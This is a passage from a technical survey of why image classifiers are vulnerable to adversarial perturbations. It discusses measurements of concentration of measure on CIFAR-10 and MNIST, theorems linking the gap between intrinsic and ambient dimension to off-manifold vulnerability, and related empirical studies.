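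Their experiments confirm the trend and show how much data the limit requires. They sampled up to a billion points from Gaussian distributions and moved inputs towards their thousandth neighbours. The share of that distance they had to move fell as the dimension rose, and at low to moderate dimensions it stayed mostly below the theoretical value. Near 100 dimensions it exceeded that value, because even a billion points were too few. With a billion descriptors of small image patches, only 22 of 10,000 inputs needed a larger move than the theorem gives, but many inputs did with the much smaller ImageNet and CIFAR-10 datasets.

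Furon found that the predicted distribution closely matched six large datasets, with ℓ often above 30 for CIFAR and ImageNet. Part of this agreement follows from the method, because Furon calculates both ℓ and the required share from the distances to the same neighbours. The downward bias of the maximum-likelihood estimator also matters little here, because the prediction depends on how quickly those neighbours accumulate at their actual distances, which is what the estimator measures.

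For ImageNet and CIFAR, both groups measured distances between the outputs of a neural network's inner layers, not between pixels. A network can turn a small change in the pixels into a large distance in this feature space, so a bound on that distance doesn't give the size of the perturbation an adversary must add to the image.

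## How concentrated are image datasets when concentration is measured directly?

Every bound so far assumes something about how images are distributed, for example that they fill a sphere or come from a smooth generator. We can avoid such assumptions by searching a dataset for a set of images that hardly grows when expanded by ε. If such a set exists, concentration of measure can't explain much of a classifier's vulnerability, whatever the dimension of the data.

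### Why one slow-growing set is enough

Let h(a, ε) be the smallest probability that an ε-expansion can have if the set itself has a probability of at least a:

h(a, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ a }.

For a = 1/2, h(a, ε) is 1 minus the concentration function. If a classifier has an error rate of a, the share of inputs within ε of an error is at least h(a, ε).

For any set A, consider a classifier that gives the true label outside A and a wrong label inside it. Its error rate is μ(A), and an adversary can reach an error from exactly a share μ(A_ε) of inputs, where A_ε is the set of points within ε of A. A theorem based on concentration alone therefore can't guarantee a larger vulnerable share at that error rate. For example, if A has a probability of 5 percent and A_ε has a probability of 6 percent, a classifier with a 5 percent error rate can have as few as 6 percent of inputs vulnerable.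 A stronger guarantee would need further information, such as the labels or the way classifiers learn.

A search can therefore refute strong concentration but not prove it. A slow-growing set puts an upper limit on h, and a better search can only lower that limit.

### Searching with boxes and balls

The search can't include every possible set. In a finite dataset, most images are farther than a small ε from all the others. Tiny balls around 5 percent of them would form a set whose expansion contains no other image in the dataset, even if the underlying distribution were strongly concentrated. Almost no new images would fall in that set.

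Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, therefore restricted the search to simple shapes. For Euclidean perturbations they used unions of T balls, and for a limit per pixel they used everything outside T boxes. Expanding these sets gives sets of the same kind, because the balls grow and the boxes shrink. The proof that the method converges needs this property, and it has two steps:

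1. Keep T fixed and draw m images. The chance that the sample misjudges the probability of any set in the family by more than δ is at most about 8·exp(nT·log T·log m − mδ²/128), which goes to zero as m grows. The same holds for the expansions, so the smallest expansion in the sample is close to the smallest true expansion within the family.
2. Let T grow, with at least T⁴ images and δ = 1/T. The sampling error vanishes, and enough balls or boxes can approximate any set. The measured minimum then converges to h(a, ε), provided h has no jump at a.

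The theorem assumes that the search finds the best set in the family, but the searches used are heuristic. For perturbations that change each pixel by at most ε, Mahloujifar and colleagues select the images in the densest parts of the dataset, group them into T clusters, draw a box around each cluster and enlarge the boxes by ε. The error region is everything outside the enlarged boxes. Expanding it by ε brings it only to the edges of the original boxes, so no image inside those can be perturbed into the error region. For Euclidean perturbations, they place balls around training images one at a time, each time choosing the ball that gains the fewest images when expanded.

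Measuring each region and its expansion on held-out images reveals overfitting. For CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 16/255 per pixel, the expansion contained 19.8 percent of the training images but 28.8 percent of the held-out ones.

### Half-spaces grow much more slowly

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which are the slowest-growing sets in the Gaussian case. But when pixels are correlated and the change to each pixel is limited, it is not known in general whether any set grows as slowly as the lower bound in their theorem.

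Half-spaces also make the expansion easy to compute. Suppose the half-space contains every x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where the weight vector w has length 1. A point outside it is at a Euclidean distance of w·x + b. If the adversary has a limit per pixel, the distance is

(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 if w uses a single pixel and √n if it weights all pixels equally. A good direction is therefore one in which the images vary a lot relative to ‖w‖₁. The search starts from each principal component and raises its weights to higher and higher powers, which moves it towards a single pixel. It then keeps the direction whose half-space grows the least.

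Prescott and colleagues also ran both methods on their simulated Gaussian data with 784 coordinates. With a = 5 percent and ε = 1, the smallest possible expansion is 26.0 percent. The half-space search gave 26.4 percent and the box search 89.8 percent, so the box method can greatly overstate concentration.

The next table gives the results for images. The first number in each pair is the probability of the region on held-out images, and the second is the probability of its expansion.

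| Dataset and required a | Limit per pixel | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.2 | 1.11% → 5.89% | 1.24% → 1.52% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% |
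| CIFAR-10, 5% | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 0.1 | 5.92% → 11.56% | 5.33% → 6.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 0.2 | 6.00% → 14.82% | 5.34% → 6.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 0.3 | 6.13% → 18.87% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN, 5% | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |

Expanding the best region from 2019 by the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 increases its share of images by 12 percentage points, while expanding the half-space increases its share by one. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier that has 5.22 percent errors and is robust on 93.7 percent of images.

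### Do the results fit a low effective rank?

Prescott and colleagues report image results only for perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel, so the Euclidean measurements come from the 2019 paper. It compares unions of balls with Gilmer and colleagues' method of cutting the data with a hyperplane. We can check both against the Gaussian formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε/√λmax), where λmax is the largest variance in any direction.

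Neither paper gives the variances. CIFAR-10's pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance is about 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. If a Gaussian spread this variance evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, its standard deviation would be 0.25 in every direction. For a region of 5.12 percent and ε = 0.981, the smallest possible expansion would be

Φ(−1.63 + 0.981/0.25) = Φ(2.29) = 99 percent.

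For the alternative, take an effective rank between 3.2 and 10, the range implied by the measurements of Salvatore and colleagues for single CIFAR-10 classes. With an effective rank of 3.2, λmax is 192/3.2 = 60, and its square root is 7.75. The prediction becomes

Φ(−1.63 + 0.981/7.75) = Φ(−1.51) = 6.6 percent.

With an effective rank of 10, it is 7.9 percent. MNIST has a total variance of about 53, and the direction of greatest variance holds about a tenth of it, so the effective rank is about 10 and √λmax is about 2.3.

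| Dataset | ε | Hyperplane, measured | Balls, measured | Predicted, variance spread evenly | Predicted, low effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.18% → 23.40% | 1.07% → 10.09% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.245 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% | 26% | 5.5–5.8% |
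| CIFAR-10 | 0.491 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% | 63% | 5.8–6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.981 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% | 99% | 6.6–7.9% |

The prediction that assumes the variance is spread over every pixel direction is far off, while the one that assumes a low effective rank fits CIFAR-10 well. The close match at an effective rank of 3.2 is partly luck, because that value was computed from single classes and these regions come from the whole dataset.

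MNIST's regions grow even more slowly than a low effective rank predicts, by a factor of two to four for the balls. Digits are far from Gaussian, and the search can exploit gaps and uneven density that the formula ignores. Slow growth doesn't prove that the data are low-dimensional, because regions also grow slowly when high-dimensional data form separate clusters.

The results for a per-pixel limit are almost no evidence about the dimension of CIFAR-10, because concentration under such a limit is weak whether the variance is spread evenly or not. If the variance were spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, a half-space that depends on a single pixel would grow from 5.22 percent to Φ(−1.62 + 0.031/0.25) = 6.7 percent at a limit of 8/255. The measured value is 6.28 percent.

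### How far are real networks from these limits?

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks networks by their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. Its table, as it appeared online in May 2026, lists a network from 2024 as the most robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That network labels 93.68 percent of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71 percent under attack. The half-space result can account for only about one of the 20 percentage points lost.

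For Euclidean perturbations of 0.5, the best network in the table is 95.54 percent accurate without an attack and 84.97 percent accurate with one, a loss of 10.6 points. Expanding the balls in the 2019 search by almost the same ε added only 0.7 points. An ordinary network's accuracy in the same table falls from 94.78 percent to zero under both kinds of attack.

The gap used to be larger. Mahloujifar and colleagues used for comparison a robust CIFAR-10 network trained by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which failed on 53 percent of images under attack. When Mahloujifar and colleagues raised the required error rate to match that network's, their own best region expanded to 29 percent. Newer networks fail on only 26 percent of images under attack. They can fall below 29 percent because they also make fewer errors without an attack.

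On MNIST, the 2019 comparison suggested that robust training had almost reached the limit set by concentration. With perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, Madry and colleagues' network failed on 10.7 percent of digits, and the best region found by the box search expanded to cover 8.3 percent. The half-space search later lowered the 8.3 percent figure to 1.75 percent, so the apparent limit was mostly due to the weakness of the box search.

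### What could the search have missed?

Prescott and colleagues divide the error of such an estimate into three parts. The chosen family of sets may not contain the slowest-growing set, the search may not find the best member of the family, and the sample may not represent the distribution. The first two errors can only make images look more concentrated than they are, so correcting them would strengthen the conclusion that concentration explains little.

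Sampling error could have the opposite effect. The formula in their proof requires more than 20 billion images to guarantee that the measurement of every half-space in CIFAR-10's pixel space is accurate to within one percentage point. But an upper limit on h requires an accurate measurement of only one half-space. With 30,000 held-out images, the standard error for an expansion of 6.28 percent is about 0.14 points. Repeated runs with different splits of the data varied by a similar amount.

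All the measurements are for pictures of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels. The half-space search needs a covariance matrix with n² entries, or 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 and 23 billion for ImageNet at 224 × 224. Averaging blocks of pixels first, as with the enlarged digits, could avoid this, because a slow-growing set of averaged pictures corresponds to an equally slow-growing set of full-size ones. Neither paper tried this, so whether ImageNet has such a set is untested.

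### Would a classifier make its errors there?

The imaginary classifier that errs only inside a slow-growing set must label every image outside it correctly, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no learning method that can produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021) make this their main objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. The function h depends only on the images, so it stays the same however we assign the labels, even though the labels affect how hard the learning is.

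They illustrate the problem with two Gaussian clusters, one per class. They prove that the slowest-growing error region is a half-space at the far end of one cluster, where the examples are easiest to classify. A trained classifier is more likely to err near the border between the classes. If the clusters have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, expanding a far-end region that contains 1 percent of the examples by ε = 0.5 raises its share to 3.0 percent. The same expansion raises the share of a band along the border from 1 percent to 7.5 percent.

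To exclude implausible regions, Zhang and Evans use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the *label uncertainty* of an image as

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

An image's label uncertainty is 0 if all human annotators choose the official label, 1 if another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 if they all choose the same other label. The average over all test images is below 0.1, but the images that robust networks misclassify average between 0.17 and 0.23. Zhang and Evans therefore search only for regions with an average of at least 0.17.

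This requirement lowers the estimated limit on robust accuracy. For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8 percent and perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, the estimate falls from 90 to about 82 percent. At a 5 percent error rate, it falls only from 92.4 to 91.0 percent. The drop at that error rate is larger for large Euclidean perturbations, from 91.8 to 82.9 percent at ε = 1.5.

Zhang and Evans's method doesn't establish that 82 percent is the most one can hope for, though they describe it that way. It comes from the best region their search found among 5,000 images, and a better search could find one that grows more slowly, which would raise the figure. They consider the new estimate more accurate because it is closer to what networks achieved at the time, 66 percent. But a poor search would also lower the estimate, as happened with the box results for MNIST. The requirement also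 describes where current networks err, so it doesn't limit a future network that errs elsewhere.

Even if these estimates are right, they leave much of the vulnerability unexplained. The best network in the RobustBench table has an error rate of 6.3 percent, which is between the two rates above, but its robust accuracy is 73.7 percent, well below both 82 and 91 percent. Zhang and Evans also let an older robust network abstain on the 2 percent of test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5 percent on all the test images to 60.4 percent on those that remained. The network had failed on most of the excluded images, but they accounted for less than 2 of the 40.5 percentage points of failures.

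## Why do trained classifiers stay vulnerable if the data are low-dimensional?

The concentration measured on CIFAR-10 explains only a small part of the accuracy that even the best networks lose under attack. A weak vulnerability bound doesn't rule out a robust classifier, but training may not find one. A common explanation is that training images determine how a network behaves only along the d directions in which they vary. In the other n − d directions, which lead off the data manifold, the output can change quickly without causing any training errors. If this is right, low-dimensional data weaken the theorems but also give real networks more directions in which they can be vulnerable.

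### Weights that training never changes

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label by the sign of the sum. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights, and each step adds multiples of training pictures to them. In MNIST the corner pixels are zero in every picture, so their weights keep their random starting values, and an adversary can shift the sum by brightening the corners. The same happens in any direction in pixel space that is perpendicular to every training picture.

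Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this argument to networks with one layer of m hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The network adds or subtracts these outputs with fixed weights of ±1/√m. The theorem assumes that all the data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace, that the pixel weights start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n, and that training changes only these weights. Their components perpendicular to the subspace then keep their initial values. Suppose k units are active (have a positive sum) at a data point. With probability at least 1 − exp(−(n − d)/16), the part of the output's gradient that points off the subspace has a length of at least

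√( k(n − d) / (2mn) ).

With half the units active and CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, this is 0.50 for d = 26, 0.48 for d = 260 and 0.35 for d = 1,536. So a lower intrinsic dimension makes the network steeper off the manifold, but once d is a small fraction of n, lowering it further has little effect, and errors in the estimates of d hardly matter here.

A steep gradient doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, because the output could level off before it changes sign. A second theorem closes this gap. It constructs one direction, the same for every data point apart from its sign, in which a perturbation of length at most

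8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(n/(n − d))

changes the label. Here N(x) is the network's output and k′ is the number of active units that push towards the other label. Melamed and colleagues show that the output at the points closest to the decision boundary grows only like a power of log n, while a typical input has length √n, so in very high dimensions the perturbation is comparatively tiny.

The guarantee is much weaker for images of realistic size. If a quarter of the units count towards k′, the bound on the perturbation's length is 45 times the output, while a typical input with n = 3,072 has length 55. The proof also needs far more off-manifold directions than hidden units, which allows at most eight hidden units for CIFAR-10 (d = 26) and about 200 for ImageNet (d = 43). Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of the proof. The gradient theorem doesn't have this restriction,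 and it suggests that much shorter perturbations would be enough.

If leftover initial weights are the problem, smaller initial weights should help. Reducing their standard deviation from 1/√n to 1/(n√2), a 78-fold reduction for CIFAR-10, limits the off-manifold gradient to 1/√n. Changing the output by 1 should then require a perturbation about as long as the input. L2 regularization, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, has the same effect if training lasts long enough. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a regularization strength of 0.0005, shrinking the untrained weights by a factor of 78 takes about 87,000 steps.

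Melamed and colleagues trained a network with smaller initial weights on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. The network became harder to fool with off-manifold and unrestricted attacks, but attacks within the 32 dimensions succeeded about as easily as before.

Real photographs don't lie in a flat subspace. According to the same paper, 216 directions account for 95 percent of CIFAR-10's variance. If the total variance is about 192, as estimated earlier, the other 2,856 directions have an average standard deviation of about 0.06. Training does change the weights in those directions, but slowly, because each step moves them in proportion to how much the photographs vary there.

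*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes an explanation for curved manifolds, but without a comparable theorem. In this account, the decision boundary settles close to the whole data manifold early in training. It then bends into shallow dimples that leave each image on the correct side, so it stays close to almost every image. Melamed and colleagues list extending their theorems to curved manifolds as an open problem.

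### How little of the surrounding space the training data cover

A classifier that withstands every perturbation of size ε must be right throughout the ε-expansion of the manifold, a tube that has n dimensions even if the manifold has two. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much of the tube a training set covers if we draw a ball of radius ε around each training point. For N points on a manifold of d-dimensional volume V, the share is at most of order

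(2π/(n − d))^(d/2) · N·ε^d / V,

which goes to zero as the codimension grows.

Their main test case, PLANES, consists of two parallel squares with sides of length 20, a distance 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 450 points cover both squares. In 500-dimensional space, however, the exact form of the bound shows that these balls fill at most 0.7 percent of the tube. Adversarial training looks for mistakes only inside such balls, so even if it removes every mistake there, more than 99 percent of the tube remains untested.

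Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks in this way with ε = 1 and still found adversarial examples at smaller distances, more easily as the codimension rose. Increasing the grid to 1,682 and then 6,498 points helped, but the networks never matched a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only 450 points and was perfectly robust at every codimension they tried.

The nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If a perturbation moves a point perpendicular to a flat surface, its squared distance to every training point on that surface grows by the same amount, so the nearest training point on that surface stays the same. The label changes only when the other class's surface becomes closer. For two parallel flat classes of dimension d, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a method with guarantees only inside balls around the training points needs at least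 2^(d/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is a factor of 8,192 for d = 26. High codimension therefore doesn't make every classifier fragile. The theorem also assumes the worst case, in which the trained classifier may behave arbitrarily outside the balls, and real networks extrapolate better than that.

Their second test case has two concentric circles, one per class. They measured the angle between each adversarial perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the share expected for random perturbations, calculated from the geometry.

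| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random perturbations within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the attacks are clearly biased toward directions that leave the manifold. At 100 and 500, almost any perturbation would leave it at nearly a right angle, so the measurements there are little evidence for the off-manifold account.

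On MNIST, changes of up to 0.5 per pixel reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero, while the nearest-neighbour classifier still recognised 78 percent of the altered digits. This comparison favours the nearest-neighbour classifier because the attack targeted the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, although the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

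### Does the weakness come from initialization or from the data?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that leftover initial weights are the main cause of the vulnerability. If training continues until it converges, the trained weights grow without limit while the untrained ones stay the same size, so the untrained weights and the vulnerability they cause become negligible.

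Their own explanation is that the data contain weak signals off the manifold. They model the data as k clusters, each with one label. Every cluster lies in a copy of the same d-dimensional space and has its own small random shift in all n directions. A network learns to use these shifts as evidence for the label, and an adversary can imitate them. In this model, the off-manifold weights are learned during training rather than left over from initialization.

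Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer after training has converged. Let τ² be the variance of the shift per coordinate and c the share of clusters with the rarer label. A perturbation off the manifold then changes the label of any typical input with high probability, and its Euclidean length is at most of order

d / (c·√(k(n − d)τ²)).

If the shifts are as large as the theorem permits, τ² is of order d/n and the length becomes √(d/k)/c times √(n/(n − d)). The last factor also appears in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues. It falls from 1.41 to nearly 1 as d shrinks from half of n to a tiny fraction of it, so the gap between n and d again has only a limited effect. The theorem's limit for on-manifold perturbations is of the same order, so the theorem doesn't show that leaving the manifold takes a smaller Euclidean perturbation than staying on it.

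The largest change to any single pixel, by contrast, goes to zero as n grows. Most of this decline comes from the choice of measure, since a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length changes each pixel less when it can spread over more pixels.

The assumptions also exclude data like photographs. Even with two clusters, one condition requires (n − d)τ² to exceed about 2,900, and another prevents it from being much larger than d. The proof therefore seems to apply only when the intrinsic dimension is in the thousands.

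In simulations with d = 100 that went beyond what the theorem covers, Haldar and colleagues found that the Euclidean perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to 10 percent fell as n rose and then levelled off. Smaller initial weights or regularization helped only slightly. This result need not contradict the improvement that Melamed and colleagues saw, because their projected digits lay entirely within the subspace and so contained no watermark to learn. Photographs vary a little in most directions, so both mechanisms could operate in them.

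In a second simulation, they held n at 2,000 and raised d, and the networks became more robust. This result doesn't isolate the effect of codimension, because they drew the cluster centres so that the typical distance between them grows as √d. Quadrupling d also doubles the separation between clusters, which would make any reasonable classifier more robust.

One test on real images added grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises n from 784 to 1,156 but doesn't change the distances between images, so d stays the same. Convolutional networks trained on the padded digits were easier to fool, although the Euclidean distance needed to fool them levelled off for wide borders. Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern under attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The geometry can't be responsible, just as it couldn't for the enlarged digits of "big MNIST", because a classifier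 that crops the border first is exactly as robust as one for the original digits.

They did not attack networks trained on CIFAR-10, for which they report only dimension estimates, 28 by maximum likelihood and 32 by TwoNN. Their test on photographs used dogs and churches from ImageNet:

| Resolution | Pixel values, n | Maximum likelihood, k = 5 | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
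| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The estimated dimension hardly changed while the number of pixels grew 25-fold. Networks with about 99 percent accuracy at each resolution became less robust as resolution rose. However, the attacks had the same per-pixel limit at every resolution, so the adversary's perturbation could be five times as large in Euclidean norm at 320 × 320 as at 64 × 64.

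### Is it codimension or simply the number of inputs?

At an intrinsic dimension of 43, ImageNet's codimension differs from its pixel count by only 0.03 percent, so an experiment that changes only the resolution of photographs cannot separate their effects. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains the vulnerability using only the pixel count, with no assumption about the data.

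Consider a single unit connected to n pixels. Networks usually start with weights of typical size 1/√n, because this keeps the unit's output at a stable scale. An adversary who may change each pixel by ε chooses every change to match the sign of its weight, so that all n contributions add up. The output moves by about

n · ε · (1/√n) = ε√n.

Random noise of the same size would move the output by only about ε, because most of the contributions cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth with √n holds at initialization for nearly all common networks, of any depth. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at 224 × 224 therefore makes an untrained network seven times as sensitive to a given change per pixel.

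The proof covers only untrained networks. In experiments, the growth with √n persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but strong regularization weakened it until it disappeared. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. They suspect that networks behave much as they did at initialization wherever they have no training data. This fits the theory of Melamed and colleagues, in which vulnerability comes from the untrained directions, and these make up nearly all of the n dimensions.

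The calculation predicts no growth in Euclidean terms, because a unit's weight vector has a length of about 1 for any n. The resolution experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues roughly agree, although the change needed per pixel fell by somewhat less than the predicted factor of √n.

The two accounts make different predictions if d changes while n stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' calculation predicts no effect, and the theorem of Melamed and colleagues predicts a small one unless d is comparable to n. Neither implies that a drop from a few hundred dimensions to a few dozen would make a network noticeably more fragile.

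### Attacks that stay on the manifold

If vulnerability comes mainly from off-manifold directions, attacks confined to the manifold should behave differently. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, made by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They also used handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST and faces, where they had to approximate the manifold with generative networks trained on each class.

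They first ran ordinary attacks on the letters, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and then looked for the image on the manifold closest to each altered letter. It was nearly always the original, so the attack had moved the picture almost straight off the manifold. As with the circles, this is partly what chance would produce. A random perturbation also has more than 99 percent of its length off the manifold, because a letter has 784 pixels but can be transformed in only six ways.

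The on-manifold attacks give stronger evidence. Stutz and colleagues changed the settings of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, and used a separate generator for each class to keep the true label the same. They found adversarial examples this way, but these were much harder to find than those made by changing pixels. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8, and usually larger.

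As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 pictures, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the network had adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply test errors that an attack finds. The link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks was clearest for the letters and handwritten characters, and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate.

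This matters for the vulnerability bounds in latent dimension because they limit how robust a classifier can be on the manifold, and more training data already reduce that part of the problem. On the letters, adversarial training improved robustness to ordinary attacks but needed roughly twice as many pictures to reach the accuracy of ordinary training.

### How far a network's classes spread through pixel space

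Salvatore and colleagues compare the natural images of a class with the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90 percent confidence. They call this set the perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and change it step by step in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in that class, until it passes 90 percent.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent accuracy and no robustness, the samples have a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for a class's natural images. TwoNN estimates a dimension of at least 500 for the samples and about 20 for the images. For an ImageNet network, the samples' participation ratio is more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread over so many directions comes close to every point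 in pixel space, so for any class, every image has a nearby point that the network confidently assigns to that class.

They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in pixel space. Its average squared distance from a random point is approximately

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of its semi-axes. Two random pixel values differ by 1/6 in mean square, and each of the n − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes that amount. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions if one treats it as a sphere.

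In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula underestimates the distance for the full-dimensional ellipsoid, giving about 11, because a sphere is a poor approximation of an uneven ellipsoid. Even 50 is far more than an attack needs, since the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a squared distance of at most about 3.

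The result depends on a set's size as well as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 extends equally in all 3,072 directions, but its average squared distance from a random point is about 468. The participation ratio doesn't measure size, because it stays the same if we shrink a set uniformly.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and their sets were farther from random noise. The average squared distance to the noise was nearly zero for the most spread-out sets and about 600 for the least spread-out. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a TwoNN estimate of about 150, far above the values for natural images. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

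In a few cases the samples became recognisable. For a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dogs and horses looked like those animals, and the sets they came from had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Samples from sets with ratios in the thousands look like noise.

### What the samples can show

The starting points probably explain much of the participation ratio of 3,060, because independent random pixel values already have a ratio of 3,072. A fragile network becomes confident after a very small change, so its samples are still almost pure noise. These samples show that the set comes close to noise images in nearly every direction, but they don't represent the whole set, which also contains most of the class's natural images.

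The correlation with robustness has the same weakness. A robust network becomes confident only after large changes to the initial noise, which replace more of it with patterns the samples share. This alone would lower the participation ratio, even if the dimension of the set had nothing to do with robustness. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from natural images and got slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the original ones. This supports using noise as a starting point for measuring distance, but they report no participation ratios for those samples.

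TwoNN doesn't resolve the problem. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 90 percent at some point, it is also above 90 percent throughout a small ball around that point. Strictly speaking, the set of inputs with confidence above 90 percent therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or fragile. Salvatore and colleagues describe their TwoNN values as lower bounds, and differences between those values reflect the spacing and spread of the samples.

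An experiment with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, is also ambiguous. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar prompts, the samples have a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a meaningless string of letters gives practically the same value. CLIP may accept a vast range of noise for any text, or the method may return a high dimension whatever the set looks like. The required match score of 0.6 also excludes most real photographs, which typically score about 0.3 for a simple prompt.

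The correlation doesn't establish a cause in real networks either. Adversarial training changes many properties at once, including the size of the gradients, and none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to change the participation ratio. One of them reaches 43 percent robust accuracy even though its ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. So a network can become considerably more robust while its sets, by this measure, still spread over much of pixel space. A more direct test would be to train a network specifically to lower the ratio and then attack it.

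### Datasets of similar dimension can differ in vulnerability

Properties of the data other than dimension may also matter. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) compares seven datasets of medical scans with four of natural images, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two groups overlap in intrinsic dimension but differ in *label sharpness*, which the paper measures by taking a sample of 1,000 images and dividing one by the smallest distance between two with different labels. Label sharpness is typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical images and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural ones. The units are unclear, since a distance of 10,000 is too large for images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, but the ratio is still meaningful. The closest pair with different labels is about 2.5 times closer in the medical datasets, where a small tumour can be the only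 difference between two scans.

Konz and Mazurowski trained six networks on each dataset and attacked them with a single gradient step. The attack usually increased a network's loss more on datasets with higher label sharpness. The correlation between label sharpness and loss increase ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for the smallest perturbations and from 0.18 to 0.58 for the largest. With eleven datasets, a correlation must be at least about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only about a third of the 24 reported values reach that. Medical and natural images differ in many other ways, and Konz and Mazurowski caution that factors they did not account for may contribute.

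They also proved that the guaranteed minimum robustness of a well-trained network is inversely proportional to label sharpness. The proof assumes that the network's output changes no faster anywhere in pixel space than it does between real images. The large off-manifold gradients that Melamed and colleagues derived violate that assumption.
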